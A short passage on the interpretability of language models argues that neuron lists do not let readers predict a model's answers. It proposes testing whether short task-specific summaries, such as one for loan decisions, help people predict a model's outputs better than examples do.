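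This makes it very unlikely that unaided readers could predict a language model's answers from a full list of its neurons. It doesn't rule out a shorter global explanation, like the two weights that could replace eight in the apartment experiments. A language model's behaviour on a narrow task, such as deciding on loan applications, might also have a short, fairly accurate summary, even if its behaviour on all text does not. To find out, researchers would have to give one group such a summary and another only examples of the model's answers, then test whether the first group predicts its answers better.
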